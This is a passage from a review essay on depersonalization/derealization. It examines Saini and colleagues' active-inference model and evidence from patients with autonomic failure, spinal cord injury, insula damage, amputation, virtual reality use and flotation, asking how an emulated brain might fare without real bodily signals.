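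ln ρₘ = ψ(αₘ) − ψ(Σα) − Σₙ { ½ ln(θₘₙσₙ²) + [(oₙ − s̃ₙ)² + σ̃ₙ²] ÷ (2θₘₙσₙ²) }

It then divides each ρₘ by the sum of all three to get a probability. The numbers αₘ measure how habitual each response is, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. The agent's current estimate of the state in channel n is s̃ₙ, and σ̃ₙ² is the variance of that estimate.

The expression in curly brackets is a penalty with two terms. The logarithm penalizes treating a channel as noisy, because a noisy channel allows only vague predictions. The fraction penalizes leaving a signal unexplained, and it grows with the square of the error. Dissociation raises the first term and divides the second by θ, so it increases the total penalty when the error is small and reduces it when the error is large.

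We can find the turning point for the single heartbeat channel in the earlier illustration, which again is not the paper's own example. Suppose all responses are equally habitual, and ignore the estimate's own variance. Dissociation then wins when

error² > σ² ln θ ÷ (1 − 1/θ)

With σ² = 25 and θ = 20, the right-hand side is about 79, so the error (the gap between the signal and the current estimate) must exceed roughly 9 beats per minute for the agent to dissociate. When the heart beats 120 times a minute and the brain estimates 95, the error is 25, and the agent dissociates. At 75 beats per minute, the estimate would be 72.5 and the error 2.5, so the agent would not dissociate.

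Once the agent dissociates, its estimate falls from 95 to 72 and the error grows from 25 to 48, which makes dissociation look even better. This feedback may help explain why Saini and colleagues' agent was almost always either fully dissociated or not dissociated at all.

The calm surroundings affect the bodily part of the rule only indirectly, by supporting the conclusion that the agent is safe. That conclusion keeps the agent's expectations for the body low and the error large.

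### How an episode becomes a habit

After each episode, the agent increases each response's α by the probability it gave that response. The two ordinary responses start with an α of 100 each and dissociation starts with 1, so dissociation has an average prior probability of about 0.5%. After 49 full episodes, dissociation's α is 50 and its probability is 20%. Saini and colleagues also ran 1,000 episodes in a row as an illustration, which would raise the probability to about 83%.

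They then simulated single episodes in which the bodily signals rose quickly, stayed high and slowly returned to normal. They converted the results into realistic heart rates afterwards, so the exact values are not predictions about patients. At first the agent's estimate rose with its heart rate, but past a certain point the estimate dropped back to normal while the heart continued to race. With more past episodes, a lower heart rate was enough to set off dissociation, and each episode lasted longer.

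The one-channel illustration shows how the same habit can produce both changes. This table uses the paper's values for α but keeps θ at 20 and the expected heart rate at 70. It assumes that the heart rate changes gradually and that the agent always makes the most probable response.

| | Dissociation begins when the heart rate rises above | Dissociation ends when the heart rate falls below |
|---|---|---|
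| First episode | 107 | 90 |
| Fiftieth episode | 92 | 81 |

In both rows, the heart rate must fall well below the rate at which the episode began before the agent starts using signals from the heart again. By the fiftieth episode, dissociation begins earlier in the rise and ends later in the recovery.

However, the simulation counts only episodes. The same updating rule would strengthen the ordinary responses whenever the agent used them, and a person with occasional panic attacks is calm most of the time. If calm hours counted too, they might outweigh the episodes and prevent the habit from forming. A better model would need a rule for which moments the brain learns from. That could also help explain why most people who have had an episode of unreality never develop the disorder.

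### Quiet bodies and surprising bodies

In this model, the process starts with a large error that the agent can neither explain nor act on. A quiet body alone does not start it. If the brain expects a heart rate near 70 and the signal stays near 70, there is almost no error to remove, and treating the signal as noise would only leave the agent worse off.

Because the rule squares the error, the error's sign makes no difference. A brain that expected 120 beats a minute and received a signal of 70 would have the same error of 25 as before, so under the rule it would also dissociate. This extends the model, since Saini and colleagues simulated only an alarmed body in calm surroundings. Their agent expects to be safe, so someone would have to add a reason for it to expect alarm. But a frightened brain that orders a faster pulse and gets no response might have this mismatch.

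The two cases would feel different, at least if perception follows the estimate. With θ = 20, silencing would leave the estimate at about 118, close to the alarm level that the brain expected. The person might then feel their heart pounding when it was not, rather than feel numb. So the extension gives a reason to think that the brain could come to discount signals from an unresponsive body, but it gives no reason to think that the result would resemble DPDR.

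The effect of a completely missing signal is harder to predict. If the brain treated the missing signal as a heart rate of zero, the error would be enormous. If it treated it as no information, the channel would drop out of the calculation and produce no error. The simulation doesn't show which would happen, because it has a value in every channel at every moment. Seth and colleagues, by contrast, would expect a loss of presence in either case, because there would be no informative signal to match.

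### Where the accounts disagree

| | What goes wrong | Weight of bodily signals |
|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues | Predictions about the body are too vague | Too low, for reasons the model leaves open |
| Gatus and colleagues | Other senses shape those predictions too much | Too low compared with the other senses |
| Ciaunica and colleagues | The brain cannot push its own sensations into the background | Too high |
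| Saini and colleagues | The brain silences a body that it cannot calm or explain | Too low, and lower with each episode |

Saini and colleagues think their account is compatible with the one by Ciaunica and colleagues, because the two might describe different stages. Silencing might come first, and people might then start to overthink because they can no longer make sense of their arousal automatically. This is plausible, since a person who has stopped feeling their body might well keep checking it. But having two stages makes both accounts harder to test, because a patient could sense too little or too much and still fit one of them.

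In one experiment, people felt a touch on the cheek while watching a touch on either their own face or a stranger's. People prone to depersonalization had an unusually small early brain response when they saw their own face. Gatus and colleagues interpret this as a sign that seeing their own face helped these people predict the touch more accurately. Saini and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment as a sign that people with depersonalization have trouble distinguishing between signals from their own bodies and signals they see on someone else's. If the result can support both interpretations, it is weak evidence for preferring one over the other.

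*Losing Ourselves* (Deane, Miller and Wilkinson, 2020) uses active inference to explain both the distressing loss of self in depersonalization and the peaceful loss of self that some meditators seek. The two experiences may have something in common, or active inference may have enough adjustable parts to fit almost anything.

Saini and colleagues' account probably fits the usual triggers best, since severe stress and panic both produce strong bodily signals. It also explains why the disorder could outlast its trigger. It fits less well with the many patients who cannot name a trigger, and its main worked example, a child abused by a caregiver, does not fit the large share of patients who report no significant childhood trauma. Saini and colleagues allow that other routes may lead to the same state.

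The evidence on bodily reactions is mixed for Saini and colleagues' model. In the model, silencing changes how the brain interprets signals from the heart but doesn't change the heart's activity, so patients should have strong bodily reactions and weak feelings. The Mainz sweat responses were consistent with this. But Saini and colleagues cite the small sweat responses from 2002 as support, and those suggest that the patients' bodies hardly reacted. The model would need another mechanism to produce such weak reactions.

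### What a simulation can show

The simulation shows that the proposed mechanism is coherent. A body that causes alarm, no useful action to take and a way to turn down bodily signals are together enough to produce sudden episodes that become longer and easier to trigger. That wasn't obvious beforehand. Writing the idea as equations also makes its assumptions easy to find and criticise.

The model by Saini and colleagues can't show that patients' brains work this way, because they chose its parameters arbitrarily and did not fit them to any patient's data. They also partly built in the result by making dissociation the only response with any effect, so the agent could hardly have found another way to cope. They point out that a real person might seek help from others, and that having this option might prevent the disorder.

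Linking the equations to the experience also requires interpretation. During an episode, the agent estimates that its heart is beating at a normal rate. A person who made the same estimate might simply feel calm. The equations don't show that they would feel like an empty shell, or that the world would look unreal. Saini and colleagues argue that experience feels detached because the body is cut off from higher-level processing. They could cite Seth and colleagues in support, since on that account a normal estimate would not be enough without a real signal to match it.

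They also suggest that silencing affects the anterior insula but not the posterior insula. Patients would still have basic information about the body, which might explain why they know that their detachment isn't real, and why people who feel detached from their hearts can still count heartbeats. But if a normal heartbeat score counts as evidence of an intact posterior insula, and a poor one would have counted as evidence of silencing, heartbeat counting does little to test the model.

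### How to tell the accounts apart

Better tests would track the brain's response to the body from moment to moment. *I sync, therefore I am* (Young, Ericson and Schooler, 2026) reviews several ways to do this. One is the heartbeat-evoked potential, which may have two parts. The early part, from about 100 to 250 milliseconds after the R-peak, seems to reflect processing of the heartbeat itself. The later part, up to about 500 milliseconds, depends more on context and attention.

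Another is phase-amplitude coupling, in which the strength of a fast rhythm rises and falls with the cycle of a slow one. The stomach produces an electrical rhythm of about one cycle every 20 seconds. In several brain regions, including the right anterior insula, alpha waves of around ten cycles a second become stronger and weaker in step with it. Researchers have found similar links between brain waves and breathing, and between brain waves and slow changes in heart rate.

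Young and colleagues conjecture that this kind of coupling has a healthy range. Too much might lead a person to take every flutter of the heart for a threat, while too little might leave them numb or depersonalized. The idea that weak coupling leads to depersonalization fits Saini and colleagues' model better than Ciaunica and colleagues', but it remains a conjecture, supported only indirectly by the review's studies of anxiety and depression. People with anxiety disorders tend to have larger brain responses to their heartbeats, and people with major depression smaller ones. Because depression so often accompanies DPDR, researchers would have to separate the effects of the two.

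A single recording at rest would probably not be enough, because coupling also changes with stress. In a pilot study, acute stress strengthened the link between the stomach's rhythm and alpha waves. Recording patients whose symptoms come and go would be more informative. If bodily signals are silenced, the later part of the brain's response to each heartbeat should shrink abruptly as an episode begins, while the heart is still beating fast and the early part stays normal. If patients are failing to ignore their bodies, the response should stay strong or grow. The existing study of heartbeat responses in DPDR compared rest with a heartbeat task, so it cannot show what happens when an episode begins.

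False heartbeat feedback could test the claim about vague predictions. Someone with precise predictions should react strongly to a false heartbeat, and someone with vague ones should barely distinguish it from a true one.

Comparing treatments is another way to test the accounts, because they recommend different ones. Saini and colleagues suggest that repeated, focused practice at sensing the body might reduce silencing over time. Ciaunica and colleagues want patients to pay a little less attention to themselves, through movement, touch and lively contact with their surroundings. The patients in Mainz felt somewhat better after attending to their breathing, which fits the first idea, but the meditators who began to feel unreal during body scans fit the second. A trial that randomly assigned patients to one of these approaches would be useful even if both theories were wrong.

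## People who lose bodily signals through injury or disease

The predictive coding accounts concern bodily signals that reach the brain, but an emulated brain with a crude body might not receive those signals. The nearest human equivalent is an injury or disease that disconnects a fairly healthy brain from part of its body. If missing signals are enough to make someone feel numb and unreal, many people with these conditions should feel that way.

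Researchers have studied four such groups, who have lost quite different things.

| Condition | What the person loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic bodily reactions, such as a faster pulse during a fright | Most sensation, including touch and the position of the limbs |
| Spinal cord injury | Feeling and movement below the injury, and some signals from the organs | Sensation above the injury, and the vagus nerve |
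| Damage to both insulas | The main area of cortex that receives signals from the organs | The organs, their nerves and other routes into the brain |
| Amputation | Signals from one limb | Signals from the rest of the body |

### A body that does not react

Pure autonomic failure usually begins in middle age. The nerves that carry the brain's automatic commands to the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate, so a fright no longer makes the heart race or the palms sweat. The organs still send signals to the brain, but those signals hardly change in response to its commands. The disease is therefore a much better test of an unresponsive body, like the simulated one with the looped heartbeat, than of missing signals.

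Most of the research on these patients' emotions comes from Critchley, Heims and their colleagues. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001) used positron emission tomography to test a two-level theory, in which the brainstem keeps a basic record of the body's state and regions such as the cingulate cortex map changes in that record as the person experiences them. The patients' brain activity differed from that of healthy people at both levels, and their emotional responses were subtly impaired.

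Critchley and Garfinkel (2015), in *Interactions between visceral afferent signaling and stimulus processing*, describe a later experiment on fear conditioning, in which people learn that a stimulus predicts something unpleasant. The patients' bodies did not react to the threatening stimuli, and their amygdala and middle insula were less active than in healthy people. The researchers also compared visible stimuli with ones shown so that people could not consciously see them. They found signs that the middle and right front parts of the insula combine feedback from the body with conscious awareness of the threat.

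This is better evidence that weak bodily feedback lowers insula activity than any of the scans of people with DPDR, because here we know the bodily reaction was missing. It doesn't show how much fear the patients felt. Critchley and Garfinkel warn against reading too much into the amygdala's signal, since nearby veins can distort it in a scanner. People with damage to the amygdala on both sides can still feel fear when they inhale air high in carbon dioxide.

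*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports that the patients' behaviour was close to normal. In one test, the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from several decks and have to discover that the decks with the biggest wins lose money in the long run. According to one influential theory, bodily reactions such as sweaty palms steer people away from the bad decks. The patients lacked these reactions but did as well as healthy people. They were also normal at recognising emotional faces, working out what other people were thinking, and judging social situations. They did worse only at emotional attribution, which typically means saying what someone in a short story would feel.

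These results are only limited evidence against numbness, because people with DPDR usually know which emotion fits a situation, and many of them would presumably pass such tests too. The researchers point out that the one test the patients did badly on may also be the one most sensitive to what a person feels, but they found no sign that the problem was specific to any one emotion, and they want the result confirmed. *Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli*, a study of people with depersonalization, goes further and lists autonomic failure and spinal cord injury among the conditions that can disrupt complex emotional responses such as empathy.

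The patients' brains are also somewhat affected, because their blood pressure can fall sharply when they stand up, which reduces the brain's blood supply. Heims, Martin and colleagues (2006) found problems with attention, mental speed and planning in *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure*. They suspected that low blood pressure was the cause, though the lack of bodily arousal might contribute. A small deficit on an emotional test could therefore come mainly from these cognitive problems rather than from a difference in emotion.

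The designers of these experiments studied how bodily reactions affect judgement and brain activity, and did not set out to measure feelings of unreality. Measuring those feelings in patients with autonomic failure could test two of the theories. If Seth and colleagues are right about presence, these patients should feel less present whenever something frightens or excites them, because the bodily change that the brain signals for never happens. Under the extension of the model by Saini and colleagues, their brains might also learn to discount signals from a heart that never responds. If these patients routinely felt that the world was unreal, their doctors would probably have heard about it, but a mild or occasional feeling would be easy to miss without a questionnaire.

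### Spinal cord injury and dulled emotion

The spinal cord carries signals from the skin, muscles and joints below the neck, and some from the organs. An injury can block all of these signals from below the damaged point. The vagus nerve runs outside the spinal cord, so even someone with a broken neck still receives a good deal of information from the heart, lungs and stomach.

The best-known evidence that spinal cord injuries dull emotion comes from interviews with 25 injured men, which the psychologist George Hohmann published in 1966. The men generally remembered feeling fear and anger more strongly before the injury. The loss was greatest in those injured highest on the spine, who had the least sensation left. Some said they still acted angry when the situation called for it but felt the anger less intensely, which closely resembles the emotional numbing in DPDR.

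Later researchers mostly failed to confirm Hohmann's finding. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher in 1988, and Bermond and colleagues in 1991, found little or no general loss of emotion, and some patients said that particular emotions had become stronger. Hohmann's interviews relied on the men comparing their present feelings with memories of how they used to feel. The men had also grown older, and using a wheelchair may have meant they got into fewer fights. These factors don't explain as easily why men with higher injuries reported a greater loss of emotion, but those men had also lost more of their former lives. The later studies relied heavily on people's descriptions of their own emotions too, so they do not settle the matter, but they make it unlikely that spinal cord injury usually causes severe emotional numbness.

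### Depersonalization scores after spinal cord injury

Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012), in *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, measured depersonalization directly by giving the Cambridge scale to 30 patients with spinal cord injuries at a hospital in Rome and to 16 healthy people. Fifteen patients had paraplegia, from chest or lower back injuries that affect the legs and often the trunk, and 15 had tetraplegia, from neck injuries that also affect the arms. Half of the injuries were complete, meaning the patient had no feeling or movement below the injury. The researchers asked about the past month because the most recently injured patient had been hurt only 45 days earlier.

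The patients scored 41.1 on average and the healthy people 22.8, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Neither average is anywhere near the usual cut-off of 70. The average in the COVID-19 lockdown survey was 49.3, so people who had to stay at home scored higher than people who could not feel their legs. (That survey used different participants and a different version of the questionnaire, so this is only a rough comparison.)

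Averages can hide a few severe cases. Based on the published figures, the patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 33 points, so several patients could have scored above 70. Lenggenhager and colleagues do not report how many did.

The groups differed on only three of the 28 questions. The patients were more likely to say that parts of their body felt as if they did not belong to them, that they had to touch themselves to make sure they had a body, and that they had lost bodily sensations such as hunger and thirst. Scores on these three questions were lowest in healthy people, higher in paraplegic patients and highest in tetraplegic patients. With 28 comparisons, one or two differences would probably be significant by chance, and only the first is convincing by a strict standard.

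More importantly, patients could agree with all three statements without being depersonalized. If a man can't feel hunger because of a spinal cord injury, his answer to the question about hunger is accurate, while the same answer from a man with a healthy spinal cord would be a symptom. The questions about emotional numbness, unfamiliar surroundings and memories that seem to belong to someone else did not distinguish the groups. The study was too small to rule out modest differences on these questions, but the strangeness patients reported seems largely confined to the body, without most of DPDR's other components.

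Some of the strangeness these patients feel is nevertheless more than an accurate report of lost signals. *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us*, a review, describes patients who feel that a body part is not theirs, or treat it as if it were an object or another person. Like people with DPDR, they know that this is irrational but cannot make the feeling stop. People with some kinds of brain damage have similar experiences but believe them.

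The review also describes evidence that people with spinal injuries often answer questions about their bodies from general knowledge rather than sensation. This could bias questionnaire answers in either direction, since someone might report a normal body because they know what a body is like, or report lost sensations because they know what their injury is supposed to do.

Lenggenhager and colleagues considered two explanations for the higher depersonalization scores. Present sensation may conflict with the brain's stored model of the body, or sight may conflict with touch, because the patients can see their legs but not feel them. The researchers preferred the second explanation because the scores were unrelated to the time since the injury. Their reasoning seems to be that a stored model would gradually adjust, while the conflict between sight and touch would continue whenever patients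 saw their legs. The argument is reasonable, but with 30 patients, the lack of a relationship is weak evidence.

Diseases of the balance organs in the inner ear provide similar evidence. Lenggenhager and colleagues cite studies in which patients who had suddenly lost balance signals reported more depersonalization than healthy people. These patients lose only a small part of their sensory input, but the loss creates a constant conflict between their vision and their sense of balance. If feelings of unreality depended on the amount of missing input, we would expect a broken neck to cause far more of them than a damaged inner ear.

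Before the main experiment in the Rome study, all participants judged several times where their hidden left index finger was. People whose answers varied more had higher depersonalization scores (a correlation of 0.47), and this seemed unrelated to whether they had a spinal injury. The researchers call the finding exploratory. Unreliable signals might contribute to depersonalization even when no signal is missing, but inattention could also explain both the scattered answers and the feeling of detachment.

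*Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions* reports that more than half of people with spinal injuries have chronic nerve pain at or below the injury, sometimes in places where they can feel nothing else. This pain may keep them aware of the lost parts of the body, which a simulated body with no signals would not do.

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Lenggenhager and colleagues mention a study that found a reduced sense of body ownership in these patients. However, many of them can still feel their bodies, so the finding may reflect lost control over the body more than lost signals from it.

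### When the insula is destroyed

Damage to the insula destroys a brain region that receives signals from the body but leaves the signals themselves in place. It is therefore a poor model of a missing body, though it is a good way to test whether an inactive insula is enough to cause numbness and unreality. A few people have survived herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, with almost no insula left on either side. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel examined one of them in 2013 and concluded that all aspects of feeling were intact.

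*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports tests of a man whose infection had damaged the insula on both sides of his brain and destroyed much of his anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex. He had serious memory problems but still recognised his own face and could tell which actions were his own. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man with damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala who felt pain and suffered from it, at times more than expected. The researchers suggest that these regions may regulate pain more than they produce the experience of it.

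In 2009, Khalsa and colleagues gave a drug that speeds up the heart to a man with damage to both insulas and the anterior cingulate. He felt his heartbeat grow stronger, much as healthy people did. When they numbed the skin of his chest, he stopped noticing the change, but healthy people given the same anaesthetic still felt it. Heartbeats therefore seem to reach awareness by at least two routes, either of which may be enough for someone to notice a pounding heart. One depends on the insula or cingulate, and another starts in the skin and runs through the somatosensory cortex.

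These results are striking, but they come from very few people. The studies of self-awareness, pain and heartbeat sensation appear to describe the same man, whose brain could be unusual. The tests of self-awareness could also fail to detect depersonalization. People with DPDR recognise themselves in a mirror and know that their hands are their own, but they lack the feeling of familiarity, and someone could pass every test of self-recognition without it.

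Research on less extensive damage is less encouraging. *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion* cites a study in which patients with insula damage rated both pleasant and unpleasant pictures as less arousing. This resembles the low arousal ratings in the 2002 experiment on depersonalization. Grunkina, Holtz and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Left Hemispheric Structures for Emotional Processing*, mention people who stopped enjoying things like music after damage to the left insula.

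It seems odd that smaller injuries would reduce feeling more than larger ones, but this may be because ratings of arousal are a more sensitive test than an interview or a painful stimulus. If so, the studies are consistent, and losing the insula can make emotions less intense without abolishing them. A moderate loss of intensity could still be part of DPDR, but the man in these studies makes it hard to believe that an underactive insula produces the whole disorder.

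### Amputees before and after balance stimulation

Amputation removes far less sensory input than a spinal injury, but researchers in Mexico have asked amputees about feelings of unreality in more detail. In *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests*, Aranda-Moreno, Jáuregui-Renaud and colleagues (2019) studied 34 people who had lost a leg above the knee because of diabetes, typically about five months earlier. All had phantom limb pain, which seems to come from the missing limb.

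The researchers tested whether stimulating the balance organs would reduce the pain. On one visit, they ran cool or warm water into one of the patient's ears, which makes the brain register a head turn that has not happened. On the other visit, a week earlier or later, the patient sat slightly off centre in a fast-spinning chair, so that the force acted on a balance organ on one side. Just before and after each treatment, patients rated 28 symptoms of depersonalization and derealization from 0 (absent) to 4 (very severe).

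The table gives the share of patients who reported each symptom. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in the average rating.

| Symptom | Rotating chair, before and after | Water in the ear, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Body feels strange or different | 78.8%, 57.6%* | 81.3%, 53.1%* |
| Body feels numb | 69.7%, 48.5%* | 68.8%, 56.3% |
| Feeling detached from one's body | 27.3%, 12.1%* | 40.6%, 25.0%* |
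| Numbing of emotions | 54.5%, 48.5% | 59.4%, 37.5%* |
| Emotions seem disconnected from oneself | 36.4%, 18.2%* | 43.8%, 28.1%* |
| Surroundings seem strange and unreal | 33.3%, 30.3% | 37.5%, 31.3% |
| Events seem to happen in slow motion | 15.2%, 48.5%* | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| Vision is dulled | 75.8%, 63.6%* | 81.3%, 68.8% |

The most common bodily complaint is weak evidence of depersonalization, because the body of someone who has recently lost a leg really is different. But more than half of the patients also reported emotional numbing before treatment, and about a third said their surroundings seemed unreal. Neither symptom simply describes the physical change, so these patients seem to have had a broader set of symptoms than the spinal patients in Rome.

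But Aranda-Moreno and colleagues had no comparison group, and the amputees had other reasons to feel numb. On a standard scale, 82% had at least mild symptoms of depression. The amputees also had advanced diabetes, which commonly damages nerves and eyesight. To measure the effect of losing a leg, researchers would need to ask the same questions of people with equally severe diabetes who still had both legs. The symptoms were also fairly mild, averaging 18 out of a possible 112 before the first treatment.

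After that treatment, the average fell to 10. Aranda-Moreno and colleagues suggest that the conflicting balance signals made the brain update its sense of the body. This would be surprising, since similar stimulation can make healthy people feel unreal. But there was no sham treatment, so some patients may have improved because they expected to, and others may have given lower scores because they were filling in the same questionnaire again. Fewer patients also complained of dulled vision afterwards, although turning in a rotating chair is unlikely to improve eyesight.

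The improvement mostly did not last either. A week later, before the second treatment, the average score was back up to 16. Only 11 of the 31 patients who returned were in pain at that point, compared with 28 of 34 at the start. If pain were the main cause of the feelings of unreality, the score should have fallen much further.

### Why partial loss may be misleading

Most people in these groups do not appear to develop anything like full DPDR. This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which any substantial loss of bodily signals makes a person feel numb and unreal. The evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because researchers could have overlooked some cases. Given the exclusions in the diagnostic criteria, a doctor whose paralysed patient felt unreal might well attribute the feeling to the injury and never mention DPDR.

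How participants were selected would also hide cases. Lenggenhager and colleagues included only people with no history of psychiatric disease, and Aranda-Moreno and colleagues excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder. These rules are sensible for most purposes, but they could exclude people whose loss of bodily signals had caused a lasting disorder.

An emulation would have no time to adapt to the loss of bodily signals, but the amputees and most of the spinal patients had not had years to adapt either. Of the spinal patients, 17 had been injured for less than a year. Patients with autonomic failure may have had years, because it develops gradually. Adaptation might still take only days or weeks. The study in Rome could not have detected such fast adaptation, because nobody took part within the first six weeks, when the loss was most like what an emulated person would wake up to.

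The patients' earlier lives may have protected them too. Researchers who tested people with autonomic failure suggest that, after decades of normal reactions, the brain can represent a bodily response "as if" it had occurred. A person who has often felt their heart pound in fear may not need it to pound again to feel afraid. An emulation of an adult would start with the same history, so the protection should carry over. We do not know how long it would last without real signals to refresh it.

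The bigger problem is that none of these people lost all contact with their bodies. *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* (Camara, Filippetti and Sel, 2025) describes chemical routes from the organs to the brain in addition to the vagus and spinal nerves. Hormones travel in the blood, and immune signals reach the brain during infection and inflammation. A complete spinal cord injury in the neck blocks most of the spinal route but leaves the others open. Khalsa's patient shows that a second route can compensate for much of what is lost with the first.

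Feelings of unreality might increase steadily as bodily signals are lost, in which case the milder effects of partial loss would give some idea of what total loss would do. Or the brain might cope well until almost no signals remain, and then fail badly. Paraplegic and tetraplegic patients in Rome did not differ significantly in their total depersonalization scores, although the tetraplegic patients had lost much more. This is some evidence against a steep, steady increase, but it is consistent with a late failure, because even the most severely injured patient in these studies still had a beating heart, a bloodstream and a vagus nerve that connected his organs to his brain.

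## Experiments that disturb bodily and sensory signals in healthy people

Injury and disease change much more than the signals that reach the brain. Someone who has just lost a leg may also be in pain and depressed, and either could make the world feel unreal. Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid most of this problem because researchers can change one kind of signal briefly and then restore it. Drugs can also make healthy people feel unreal, but they act on the brain itself, while a headset only changes what the brain receives.

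### Half an hour in a headset

Some gamers complain online that they feel detached from themselves or the real world after playing in virtual reality. To test whether the headset caused this, Peckmann, Kannen and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual reality induces symptoms of depersonalization and derealization*, randomly assigned 80 adults without psychiatric or neurological disorders to play the fantasy game *Skyrim* in a headset or on an ordinary computer screen. According to VR Room's *Study shows* (2022), each group had 40 people and played for 30 minutes. Participants reported their current symptoms on a version of the Cambridge scale just before playing, just after, a day later and a week later.

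Dolan (2022) reports in *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* that symptoms tended to be higher just after the game in both groups but rose more in the headset group. Even in that group, they stayed below clinically significant levels and were evident only directly after playing. Niclas Braun, who led the research, told Dolan it was still unclear whether long-term use would strengthen or weaken such symptoms.

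The screen group makes this trial useful because half an hour of *Skyrim* seems to leave people feeling slightly unreal whether they play it on a screen or in a headset. Without that group, the researchers might have attributed the whole increase to the headset. We can't tell from the trial which feature of the headset caused the additional increase. It might be the wide view that turns with the player's head, or motion sickness. Expectation may also have contributed, since participants knew which group they were in and someone who has just taken off a headset may expect the room to look odd.

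The headset group rated the game as looking significantly more real than the screen group did. So the more realistic version left people feeling less real afterwards, the opposite of what we would expect if crude simulation were the main problem.

*Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation* (van Heugten-van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues, 2018) reports a smaller experiment that tested a more specific fault in 25 visitors at a museum open day. Each visitor sat in a swivel chair and wore a headset that showed live video from a camera three metres in front of them, so they saw themselves from outside. One experimenter touched the visitor's real shoulder while another touched the air below the camera, where the shoulder of someone standing there would be. An experimenter behind the camera also copied the visitor's arm movements, then threw a ball at the camera and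 asked the visitor to catch it.

After at most five minutes, the visitors scored higher on a standard questionnaire about dissociation. The published test statistic implies that scores rose for at least 19 of the 25. Scores rose most on questions about time moving in slow motion, looking at things from outside the body, feeling disconnected from the body, and feeling that the body had changed.

Some of these answers may simply be accurate, like those of the spinal patients who could not feel hunger. A person who watches the room through a camera three metres away really is looking at things from outside their body. The experiment also had no comparison group, and the visitors answered the same questions twice within minutes, so they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. They also said they enjoyed the exercises, whereas people with DPDR rarely say they enjoy their symptoms.

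### Why a convincing virtual body might make things worse

If headsets caused lasting feelings of unreality, people who used them for more hours should have more symptoms. *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* (Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann, 2023) reports a preregistered online survey of 754 users that tested this. After controlling for other factors, Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann found no linear relationship between symptoms and time spent in virtual reality over the past six months. They conclude that common virtual reality experiences do not cause long-term symptoms in most users.

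Some groups did report more symptoms, including younger women and people who experienced stronger embodiment (roughly, the sense that the virtual body is one's own). Secondary analyses also found more symptoms in newer users and people with longer sessions.

In the survey, users had more symptoms when the virtual body was more convincing. This does not fit well with the idea that a poor body makes people feel unreal, which predicts that users whose virtual bodies feel like clumsy puppets are most at risk.

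One explanation is that the more a person identifies with a virtual body, the stranger it may feel to return to the real one. *Body-technology interfaces* proposes a condition called "virtual depersonalization disorder", in which people who have spent a long time in a virtual body find their physical body foreign or inadequate, and the physical world less vivid. Neither diagnostic manual includes it. If this explanation is right, the survey is weak evidence of how an emulated person would feel inside a simulated body, because they would have no other body to return to. They might still compare the simulated body with their memory of the old one.

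Alternatively, embodiment may not cause the symptoms at all. People who easily become absorbed in a film or a game may be more likely both to identify with a virtual body and to feel unreal in daily life. The survey collected its data at one time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Virtual bodies are also only partly convincing, because they move when the user moves but have no heartbeat or stomach of their own. Perhaps a body that looks right but feels empty is more disturbing than one that is obviously fake. I know of no experiment that has tested this, and one would be valuable before anyone builds a simulated body with realistic limbs but no internal organs.

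The result for newer users is similarly ambiguous. They may adapt with experience, or those who feel worst may give up virtual reality and so be missing from later surveys.

Psychiatric trials of virtual reality treatments follow patients over time, so they could have provided much better evidence about side effects. But in *Adverse Effects of Virtual and Augmented Reality Interventions in Psychiatry*, Lundin, Yeap and Menkes (2023) found that 45 of 73 such studies did not mention adverse effects. The effects they list from the other studies include motion sickness, anxiety and cigarette cravings, but not feelings of unreality. This is weak reassurance, because researchers are unlikely to hear about such feelings unless they ask. Lundin and colleagues recommend that future trials measure dissociation.

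### Floating in the dark

Flotation tanks come closer to removing bodily and sensory signals. *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST* describes the usual set-up, in which a person lies almost weightless in a dark, quiet tank or pool of skin-temperature water, with enough Epsom salt to make floating effortless. Touch and the position of the limbs hardly change.

In *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST* (2024), Hruby, Schmidt and colleagues had 50 healthy people float for an hour and, on another occasion, lie on a warm waterbed in the dark for an hour, in random order. This is a strict test because the waterbed also removes light and most movement. They found that floating could produce an altered state of consciousness, in which people lost their sense of where their bodies ended and their sense of time became distorted.

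*Taking the body off the mind* reports that, after floating, people had weaker connectivity between the default-mode network, a set of brain regions active when people think about themselves, and the regions that sense and move the body. The paper also says that people who float often describe out-of-body experiences.

Some of this sounds like depersonalization. JM, the patient who had trouble tapping along with his heartbeat, also sometimes felt that his body was floating. But flotation usually leaves people deeply relaxed, and earlier studies found that it briefly relieved anxiety, low mood and pain. In an early trial with people who had anorexia, it reduced anxiety and body image disturbance and improved interoception. So losing the outline of one's body is not enough to cause distress, at least for someone who chose to enter the tank and expects to leave within an hour.

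Flotation is poor evidence about missing signals from the organs, because those signals continue and may become easier to notice. *Taking the body off the mind* calls "sensory deprivation" a misnomer, because people in the tank become more aware of their breathing and heartbeat. Gatus and colleagues' theory would predict this. If sight and hearing normally mask signals from inside the body, people should notice those signals more when there is nothing to see or hear.

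An early simulated body would probably have the reverse problem, with plenty to see and hear but very little input from the heart and gut. If anything, the flotation results suggest that a brain can cope with an hour of little input from the outside world if the signals from inside the body are good. The results don't show whether it could cope without those internal signals.

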